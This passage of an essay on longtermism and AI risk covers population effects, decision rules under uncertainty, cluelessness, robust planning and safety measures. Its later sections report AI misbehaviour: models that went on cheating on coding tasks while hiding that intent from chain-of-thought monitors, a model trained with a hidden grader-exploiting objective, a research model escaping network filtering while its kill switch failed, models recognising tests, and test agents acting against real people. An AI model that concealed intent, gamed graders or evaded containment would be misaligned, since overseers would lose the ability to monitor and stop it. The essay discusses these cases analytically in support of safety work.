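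They also calculate that saving a life with bed nets and adding enough capital to support that person would cost about $45,000. If the population stayed larger forever, $100 spent this way would add 275 billion lives to a future of 10²⁴. This is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, but about a quarter of their figure for AI.

The weak point is the assumption that the effect on population lasts for ever. Alexandrie and Eden warn that technology could transform reproduction, and few people would expect family sizes a million years from now to depend on a war in 2040. If the war's effect on population lasted a thousand years on average, about 50 billion future lives would be lost. That is a terrible loss, but only 0.05% of 10¹⁴. Their result is a good reason not to assume recovery and to take disasters short of extinction more seriously. It does not show that those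 disasters are as bad as extinction in the long run, and it gives no reason to ignore the long run.

### Risk aversion and very small chances

Some people would accept a lower expected benefit to avoid a terrible outcome, which usually strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. Suppose the future is worth 100, but there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe makes it worth nothing. One policy raises the 100 to 101, and another removes the risk. They increase expected value by almost the same amount, 0.99 and 1 respectively. A cautious planner who values each outcome by its square root would find the second policy about twice as good as the first.

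But if the worst possible future is one full of suffering, the cautious planner should worry about that more than about extinction.

Another reason for caution is the chance of making no difference. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but almost certainly saves nobody. They consider this problem one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They reply that rules for ignoring tiny chances also have strange consequences, and that a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe isn't tiny, since drivers wear seat belts against smaller risks. This reply is fair for a government spending $1 billion, but much less convincing for a donor giving $10,000, whose chance of making the difference would be one in ten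 billion.

### Duties to people alive now

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or pay for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. This would save 50 lives on average, so someone who adds up benefits would fund the research. But it would raise each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the money would save each patient from certain death.

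Many people think it would be wrong to let a man on a railway line die to spare any number of passengers a short delay. Curran argues that small claims like the passengers' should not add up to outweigh the man's. Curran also argues that most people in the far future have similarly small claims on us, because any one project barely changes their prospects.

The same reasoning also seems to forbid ordinary disaster prevention. Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing ten million people. Preventing this would save 5,000 lives on average, but no resident's claim is as strong as that of a single patient who will die without treatment. Curran concedes that a government should be able to deal with the volcano. One of Curran's answers is that a whole programme of disaster prevention is likely to save someone eventually, while a project against a one-off AI catastrophe probably won't.

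Greaves and MacAskill raise a similar objection about voting and fighting in a just war, though they admit that their examples don't involve abandoning identified people who could be saved. The size of the risk also matters. If a law reduced everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%, each person would have a strong claim to it. Curran's argument is therefore strongest against small donations and speculative research, and weakest against a policy that greatly reduces a large risk.

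Greaves and MacAskill also limit the duty in the fifth step, saying that it does not justify atrocities and that it overrides only fairly minor personal interests.

### Attention to present harm

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp agree that future people matter but object to multiplying a guessed probability by trillions of lives. They argue that the result will outweigh any present concern, including human rights, and that the calculation gives the guess a precision it doesn't have. They also say that this way of thinking suits AI companies, which can fund research on distant dangers while avoiding responsibility for discrimination, bad working conditions and the water their data centres use.

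The complaint about precision is right about the AI estimate in the table of uses for $100, since that estimate rests on two guesses. The complaint about money needs more evidence. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research, but they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to people whom AI is harming now. Helping those people and protecting future people can also overlap. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights abuses could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats. If so, a longtermist has a reason to fight those abuses today. Müller and Spielkamp would probably answer that rights should not depend on such a calculation, and a longtermist who accepts firm limits on what we may do for the future can agree.

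### Minimal and expansive longtermism

How much the present would lose also depends on which version of longtermism is true. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the usual argument supports only a minimal version, under which some philanthropists, officials and people choosing careers should do much more about existential risks from technology. They contrast it with an expansive version in three respects:

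| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to improve the far future | Perhaps only reducing existential risks from technology | Many kinds of action |
| Decisions in which the far future matters most | A few, such as how to divide a large budget | Nearly all, perhaps even what to eat for breakfast |
| Resources needed | Perhaps under 2% of world output | Possibly over 50% |

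To show how uncertain the last row is, they assume that each doubling of spending on existential risk does the same amount of good, and that consumption works the same way. In their example, the world spends about 0.001% of its output on these risks. If the next dollar spent on them does ten times as much good as it would for someone living on $500 a year, spending should rise to about 0.25% of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much, spending should rise to 71%, leaving each person about $3,600 a year to live on.

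Greaves and Tarsney doubt that a society could sustain such a sacrifice without burnout and revolt. They find it somewhat more plausible that cheap, direct safety measures would run out early, after which good government, education and prosperity would be the best protection. They consider the case for expansive longtermism much more speculative. Müller and Spielkamp have most reason to fear the expansive version, because a government could accept minimal longtermism and still spend nearly all its budget on people alive today.

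### What each view favours

Someone who rejects strong longtermism can still have reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe, and people who accept it may disagree about which catastrophe to prevent first.

| View | Preventing extinction | Preventing a bad lock-in | Reducing suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Strongly, if future lives would be good on average | Strongly | Yes, alongside increasing happiness |
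| Narrow person-affecting view | Yes, for people alive now | Mainly for people alive now | Yes, for people alive now and, on some versions, by preventing miserable lives |
| Wide person-affecting view | Yes, for people alive now | Strongly | Yes |
| Suffering-focused view | Depends on how much suffering the future would hold | Strongly, if the lock-in would cause suffering | Above all else |
| Pure time preference of 1% a year | Yes, mostly for the next century or so | Yes, mostly for the next century or so | Yes, the sooner the better |
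| Small claims don't add up | Yes, if it greatly lowers each person's risk | Yes, if it greatly improves each person's prospects | Yes, starting with those who suffer most |

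## Choosing when the probabilities are in doubt

Governments have to choose policies on AI even if forecasters never agree on the risk. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices, and people who agree on every fact can reach different decisions if they follow different rules.

### One table, three answers

Suppose a government can carry on as it is, stop AI development now, or prepare to stop by creating the legal powers, monitoring and agreements that a halt would need. The losses in this table are invented, and larger numbers are worse.

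| Policy | AI is safe by default | AI is dangerous but fixable | AI is dangerous and hard to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Prepare to stop | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Stop now | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The standard rule is to multiply each loss by its probability, add the results, and choose the policy with the lowest total. If the three futures have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the expected losses are:

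- Carry on: 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 = 14
- Prepare to stop: 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 70 = 14.5
- Stop now: 50

In the first case, carrying on is slightly better than preparing. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, preparing is clearly better, with an expected loss of 19 compared with 28 for carrying on. In both cases, the fixable danger is three times as likely as the other one. If that ratio holds, preparing becomes the better policy once the total chance of danger passes about 21%.

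A government that doesn't trust any of the probabilities could use minimax regret. Regret is a policy's loss minus the smallest loss that any policy would have produced in the same future. The smallest losses here are 0, 20 and 50.

| Policy | Regret if safe | Regret if fixable | Regret if hard to fix | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare to stop | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
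| Stop now | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, so the government should prepare. If it only wants to minimize its worst possible loss, it should stop now, because the worst loss from stopping is 50, compared with 100 and 70 for the other two options.

Someone who ignores probabilities and only wants to avoid the worst loss would stop AI even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Minimax regret can also give a different answer when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth policy would lead to a loss of 90 in the first two futures and nothing in the third. Its largest regret is 90, so the government would not choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret from preparing to 70, because the government could have avoided the whole loss in the third future. The largest regret from stopping is still 50, so under minimax regret the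 government should now stop.

Preparing looks like the sensible choice in this table. Its expected loss is only 0.5 higher than that of carrying on under the first set of probabilities, and 9 lower under the second. But this depends on preparing causing a small loss in the safe future. If that loss were 30 instead of 10, carrying on would have the lower expected loss under both sets.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

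Expected value favoured Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-a-trillion gamble because the prize was so large, and a large enough loss can distort the expected values in the table in the same way. Suppose someone adds a future with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening, in which carrying on causes a loss of a quadrillion. This adds 1,000 to the expected loss from carrying on, so the original three futures hardly matter. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, can outweigh a guaranteed benefit as long as the outcome is good enough.

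Estimates of the size of the future easily produce such numbers. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom that allows for space settlement and digital minds. If his estimate of the future's size has even a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

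The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a chain of gambles to show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. Suppose you can choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 99% chance of saving 10,000. Most people would probably choose the gamble. Each further gamble multiplies the number of people by ten and the probability by 0.99. Each trade looks as good as the one before, but after 1,000 trades the chance of saving anyone is only about 0.004%. Someone who prefers saving the original 1,000 people to taking the last gamble has to reject one of the trades or have circular preferences.

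One solution is to ignore chances below some threshold, such as one in a million. But suppose a company deploys ten million AI agents, each with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster. The company could ignore the risk from each agent, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Another solution is to limit how bad any outcome can be. But once a disaster is close to the limit, another billion deaths would hardly count.

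Fanaticism is a serious objection to projects that are worthwhile only because of a tiny chance of an enormous future, as in some of Tarsney's calculations. A planner can check for this by leaving out the vast futures and seeing whether the project is still worth its cost. Fanaticism is not a good objection to AI risk work as a whole, because even the sceptics' 0.12% estimate in the 2023 study is far larger than the probabilities that cause the problem.

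### Effects that nobody can weigh

People also can't foresee most of the effects of what they do. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness*, published in 2016, considers someone who helps an old woman across a road. This small act delays other people by a few seconds, and that changes who is born, just as a new law does. Everything those children do is then partly a result of the help. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that such effects are unlikely to cancel out. If there are 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average.

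Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance shouldn't affect decisions. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected value, even though the actual effects won't.

The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten colours. Greaves replies that this only shows that the principle has limits, and points out that statisticians rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials.

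Greaves is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets against malaria save children's lives. This could increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population could damage the environment or produce more inventors. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

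Preparing to stop AI could similarly do good or harm. It could give researchers time to make AI safe, but it could also make companies hurry to finish before the new powers take effect, or give a future government the tools to seize control.

One response is to use imprecise probabilities, holding a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a black ball could be anything from zero to two-thirds, and someone who says "one-third" seems to claim more knowledge than they have.

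Mogensen considers how to act on such a set. Under the maximality rule, an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value for every probability in the set. A government that couldn't choose between the table's two sets of probabilities could carry on or prepare, but not stop now, because each of the other two options has a higher expected value under both sets.

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500, and Make-A-Wish, which spends an average of $7,500 on a treat for a sick child. Saving a life does more direct good. But suppose the future will contain 100 trillion people if humanity survives. Raising the chance of extinction by one in 100 trillion would then mean one fewer life on average, which cancels out the life saved. Nobody can rule out that a donation to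 the malaria charity has such a small effect, so under the rule a donor does not have to prefer that charity.

He argues, without recommending Make-A-Wish, that philosophers have no convincing decision theory that takes this uncertainty seriously, gives full weight to the long run, and still supports the usual advice about charity. He also doubts that there is good evidence that projects aimed directly at preventing extinction are effective.

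The maximality rule has its own problems. Mogensen discusses a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. One pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the other pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But the rule allows someone who thinks the event's probability could be anything from 10% to 80% to refuse each bet in turn, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. A stricter rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected value, avoids this mistake if the person plans ahead, but Mogensen considers that rule far too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality.

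Greaves is unsure how serious a problem cluelessness is. Most people aren't paralysed when they choose a degree, a job or whether to have children, even though they have conflicting reasons and no formula for weighing them. She suggests that either donors worry too much about cluelessness or philosophers have not yet explained what is special about the donors' situation.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

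Even a wide range of probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) uses "ignorance" for situations where people don't know the relevant outcomes or causes, and so can't give even a plausible range.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, argues that everyone is in this position when trying to do the most good for the whole world over all time. The argument has three premises:

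1. To prefer one action on these grounds, people need a reason to expect that a perfect reasoner, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and the two actions can't be compared.
3. Their understanding really is that coarse, partly because some consequences have not occurred to anyone.

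It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another because of its total effect on the world. DiGiovanni supports the third premise by noting that people trying to improve the long-run future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good action look bad. For example, paying for AI safety research could make AI products more useful and so speed up the race to build dangerous systems.

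One reply is that we can ignore the unknown effects because they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni answers that each newly discovered effect is evidence about those still undiscovered, so there is no reason to expect the good and bad to balance perfectly. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the claim that nobody can judge whether the unknown effects are more likely to be good or bad.

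*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) disputes that claim. The essay accepts that it is often extremely hard to tell which action is best, but argues that it is premature to conclude that no amount of investigation could help. It points out that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad for the world overall. If an argument implies otherwise, we should be more confident that one of its premises is false than that its conclusion is true. The essay also proposes that actions with good short-run effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects.

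The nuclear war example is persuasive, but the proposed link between short-run and long-run effects is less helpful for AI. In the short run, developing AI brings visible benefits, such as new medicines and cheaper services, and stopping has visible drawbacks. Someone who relied on this link could therefore favour continuing even if it led to a catastrophe in twenty years.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis (2023) treats cluelessness as having fragile probabilities, which further thought or evidence could change a lot. A fragile probability is still usable, and its fragility shows the value of research. Suppose the government puts the chance of danger at 20%, but expects a study to change this to 5% or 35%, with equal probability. Without the study, it carries on and expects to lose 14. With the study, it carries on if the answer is 5%, for an expected loss of 3.5,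 and prepares if the answer is 35%, for an expected loss of about 17.9. The average is 10.7, so the study is worth about 3.3.

Another approach is to set aside the effects that nobody can assess. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop two versions of this in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In "bottom-up" bracketing, a decision-maker leaves out each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. In "top-down" bracketing, the decision-maker looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear.

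Suppose a law will give two points of well-being to either Ann or Ben and take one from the other, and nobody has any idea who will gain. A bottom-up planner ignores the effects on both, because the law could be bad for either, and so sees no reason to pass it. A top-down planner considers them together and passes the law, because their combined well-being is certain to rise by one point. The top-down answer seems better here. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle, though they argue that a careful planner can avoid losing out as a result. They also conclude that it favours helping people soon over trying to improve the distant future.

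In August 2026 a forum for people interested in effective charity held a competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, did not award the top prize of up to $50,000. Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that some choices are unjustified whatever the probabilities are. Suppose carrying on leads to a loss of 0 if AI is safe and 100 if it is dangerous, stopping leads to a loss of 100 if AI is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, and a confused compromise leads to a loss of 60 either way. Tossing a coin to decide between carrying on and stopping has an expected loss of 50 whether AI is safe or dangerous, so it is better than the compromise whatever the probabilities are.

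Thornley's argument rules out some bad policies but doesn't help anyone choose between carrying on and stopping. DiGiovanni's argument applies to inaction as much as to action, so it doesn't favour doing nothing. DiGiovanni also accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. A government has a duty to protect its own citizens, and it can partly foresee how its policies will affect them over the next few decades. That is enough to justify many precautions against AI catastrophe, but not to show that they are the best thing anyone could do for the next million years.

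### Testing policies against many futures

Robust policies do acceptably across many possible futures, though they may be best in none. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a way to find them in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The method, now known as robust decision making, has four main steps:

1. Propose several policies, and decide what would count as failure.
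2. Simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying whatever people are unsure about.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. Revise the policies to deal with those conditions, and run the simulations again.

Suppose the government treats any loss above 40 as a failure. Its analysts simulate 1,000 futures with different speeds of AI progress, different times needed to make AI safe, and different responses from rival countries. Carrying on fails in 420 of them and preparing fails in 180. Stopping now always produces a loss of 50, so it fails in all 1,000. The analysts find that 150 of the 180 failures of preparation happen when a rival keeps building AI and making it safe takes more than five years. Adding a treaty with inspections increases the loss by 5 in every future but reduces the failures to 70. Officials can then discuss whether such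 a rival is likely enough to justify the extra loss from the treaty.

This question is much easier to answer than how likely AI is to cause extinction. The 180 failures don't mean that preparing has an 18% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the futures for variety, not likelihood. The results also depend on the definition of failure. If the government tolerated losses of up to 55, stopping would succeed in every future instead of failing in all of them. The simulations also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of, so the method does not overcome DiGiovanni's objection.

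### Preparing for crises without ranking them

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply some of these principles to AI. They rate the capabilities governments would need in a crisis, without using computer simulations of the crises. They object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19.

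Their scenarios cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type of threat, they create eight combinations by varying three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis deliberately. They look for variety because a narrow set of scenarios distorts the results. For example, the US once based its list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

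They then ask what a government would have to do in each scenario. If an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need legal power to make the computers' owners shut it down. The researchers rate each capability on whether it would apply, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it could do to others.

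The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it listed. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules it tried, including rules that prioritised avoiding harmful side effects or insuring against the worst cases. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis completely. Mobilising institutions could do this in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting the use of a dangerous system. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time.

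Mengesha and colleagues treat their ranking as tentative because they did the rating themselves, with at most two people rating each capability. The claim to avoid predictions also has a weakness, because counting the scenarios in which a capability helps gives every scenario the same weight, including those that most experts would consider far-fetched. Even so, governments can use the method to find gaps in their capabilities. If no agency has the power to shut down a runaway AI, officials can give one that power without agreeing on how likely they are to need it.

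### Plans that change with the evidence

Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would make them change their policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessment. Besides the completion of multi-week software projects, they suggest the point at which AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also list developments to monitor:

| What to monitor | What a change could show |
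|---|---|
| Tests of reasoning that AI can't pass from memory | Whether current methods can produce general ability |
| The share of AI research that AI does | Whether progress could suddenly speed up |
| Productivity in companies and the whole economy | How quickly AI is changing work |
| The cost of training models, and whether bigger training runs still help | Whether current methods are reaching their limits |
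| Performance on cyber, biological and autonomous tasks | Whether AI can carry out attacks as well as describe them |

The timing of each policy should depend on the relevant evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments have to set up the benefits and training programmes earlier, since these take years to build.

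An imperfect trigger can still be useful. Suppose officials put the chance of dangerous AI at 15%, which is low enough that carrying on is the better choice in the original table. They have a test that gives a warning 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the chance of danger is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%, so they should start preparing.

But triggers are often too vague. Researchers could argue for months about whether AI has "substantially automated" half of their work. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI companies have adopted "if-then commitments", which specify the safety measures they will take if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The companies' thresholds differ, however, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Commercial pressure also gives companies a reason to interpret doubtful results in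 their own favour.

Triggers can also come too late. Suppose officials think AI would be dangerous once it could complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, and they need 18 months to respond. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times while they respond, a 32-fold increase. They would therefore have to set the trigger at about 31 hours, barely above the 27 hours METR reported for public models in November 2026. An early trigger produces more false alarms, but waiting for unmistakable evidence would leave no time to act.

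Even a clear and timely trigger may not change policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore advise governments to use the indicators to guide regular reassessment, not to trigger automatic responses. That is reasonable for a decision as disruptive as stopping AI development. For precautions that cause little disruption, a better rule would be to name an agency in advance and require it to act within a month of a warning unless it publishes its reasons for waiting.

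## Actions that lower the chance of an AI catastrophe

People can lower the chance of an AI catastrophe through safety research, tests with rules about when to stop, limits that rival companies and countries agree on, and preparations that help society survive a disaster. These actions would help someone born in 2200 mainly by preventing something irreversible. If a research programme lowers the chance of a permanent AI takeover from 5% to 4%, that person's chance of living in a world that humans still control rises by about one percentage point, unless a later takeover cancels the gain.

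### Safety research

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intended, even when nobody is watching. Other researchers try to make the system's reasoning understandable, so that people can spot a bad aim before the system has enough power to act on it. Success would matter for centuries, because people who stay in control can correct most of their other mistakes later.

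Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this reasoning and flag any plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that this caught far more cheating on programming tasks than watching the model's actions alone. But when they also penalised the model for writing down its intention to cheat, it often kept cheating without saying so. A company that trains a model to produce reasoning that looks good can therefore lose these warnings.

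Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, an approach called interpretability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that grade AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is evidence that people can find a hidden aim, though the model was much weaker than today's and the training data contained many of the clues.

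Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of neural networks. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and investigating why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

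One reason for the hurry is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many properties that let people oversee AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The change has a long-term drawback, because a monitor built for the models of 2027 may not work on those of 2040, while a full understanding of neural networks might. But if there is an even chance that the decisive systems arrive within three years, there is at least an even chance that a ten-year programme will finish too late. Some researchers should probably continue the slower work, although few people are available for either approach. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most serious problems from AI.

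DiGiovanni's worry that safety research could speed up the race to build dangerous systems has some basis. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. The technique also helped turn language models into products that sell. Suppose companies would otherwise deploy ten powerful systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.6%. If a new method halves the risk from each system but makes the systems so dependable that companies deploy thirty, the total risk rises to 14%.

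This is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but not to stop. Companies will pay for dependable products without encouragement, but monitoring mostly adds to their costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. Outside money for monitoring and audits therefore probably speeds up the race very little. Alignment research could also help a dictator who wants AI to enforce a constitution forever, since that too requires AI with reliable aims, and this side effect is harder to avoid.

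### Tests, and rules for stopping

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker or on its own. Testers try to get the model's best performance, for example by disabling its refusals of harmful requests, and then set it tasks such as breaking into a practice network. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) lists such tests among five safeguards against the worst misuse. The others are filtering training data, further training, monitoring use, and controlling access.

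Companies' if-then commitments depend on tests like these. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies commonly include conditions for halting development.

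A safety case requires the developer to argue from evidence that an activity is safe, as nuclear plant operators must. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It also says that making these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

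A simple safety case for a training run might make three claims:

- The model cannot reach the internet.
- If it does, a monitor will notice.
- Engineers can then stop it quickly.

If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, all three would fail together only once in a thousand times.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 tested all three claims, and two proved false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that a research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The model did little harm, but a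 more capable one could do a great deal in that time.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the new arrangements. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

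A Chinese account of the September guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more detail about the reviews. A second staff member looks for flaws in each safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also promises to publish what it learns from investigations of serious incidents.

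The repairs and reviews, unlike the eleven days without training, might make a difference to someone born in 2200 if they are still in place when OpenAI trains a system that could do permanent damage.

A model can also pass a safety test and still be dangerous. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of every 10,000. Testers who try 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and they would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, the problem would occur about 100 times a day. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Under OpenAI's guidelines, staff should check for this.

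Testing AI for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its work.

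Many critics doubt that companies will keep promises that they write, interpret and revise themselves. The events of August 2026 give some support to both this doubt and the opposing view. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Test evidence therefore changed what the company did, at considerable cost. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the same time. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, cited its own 186-page risk report. Both companies were heading towards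 stock market listings, so each had a financial interest in its own verdict.

The best answer to the critics is to make the promises legally binding. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release and should consider banning the most dangerous capabilities. The UK has not gone that far. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers, but hopes that shared practice will later inform formal standards.

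### Limits that rivals share

A single company can remove only part of the total risk by being careful. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade, for a total risk of about 14%. If one of them cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11%. If all three do, it falls to about 3%. The careful company may also lose customers to the other two, which would then build more of the powerful systems.

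On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change as confidence in safety grew. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

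Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gave the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be its inverse, 4. A model choosing among four equally likely words each time would get the same score.

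Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached its limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. The limit could then make matters worse, because a system trained on rewards may learn to get high scores from its grader instead of doing what the people it works for want. Kaplan's criticism is persuasive against a limit based on perplexity alone, but weaker against one that also depends on tests of what a model can do.

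Computing power is an imperfect measure too. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer, so some of the world's most capable models may fall outside the definition.

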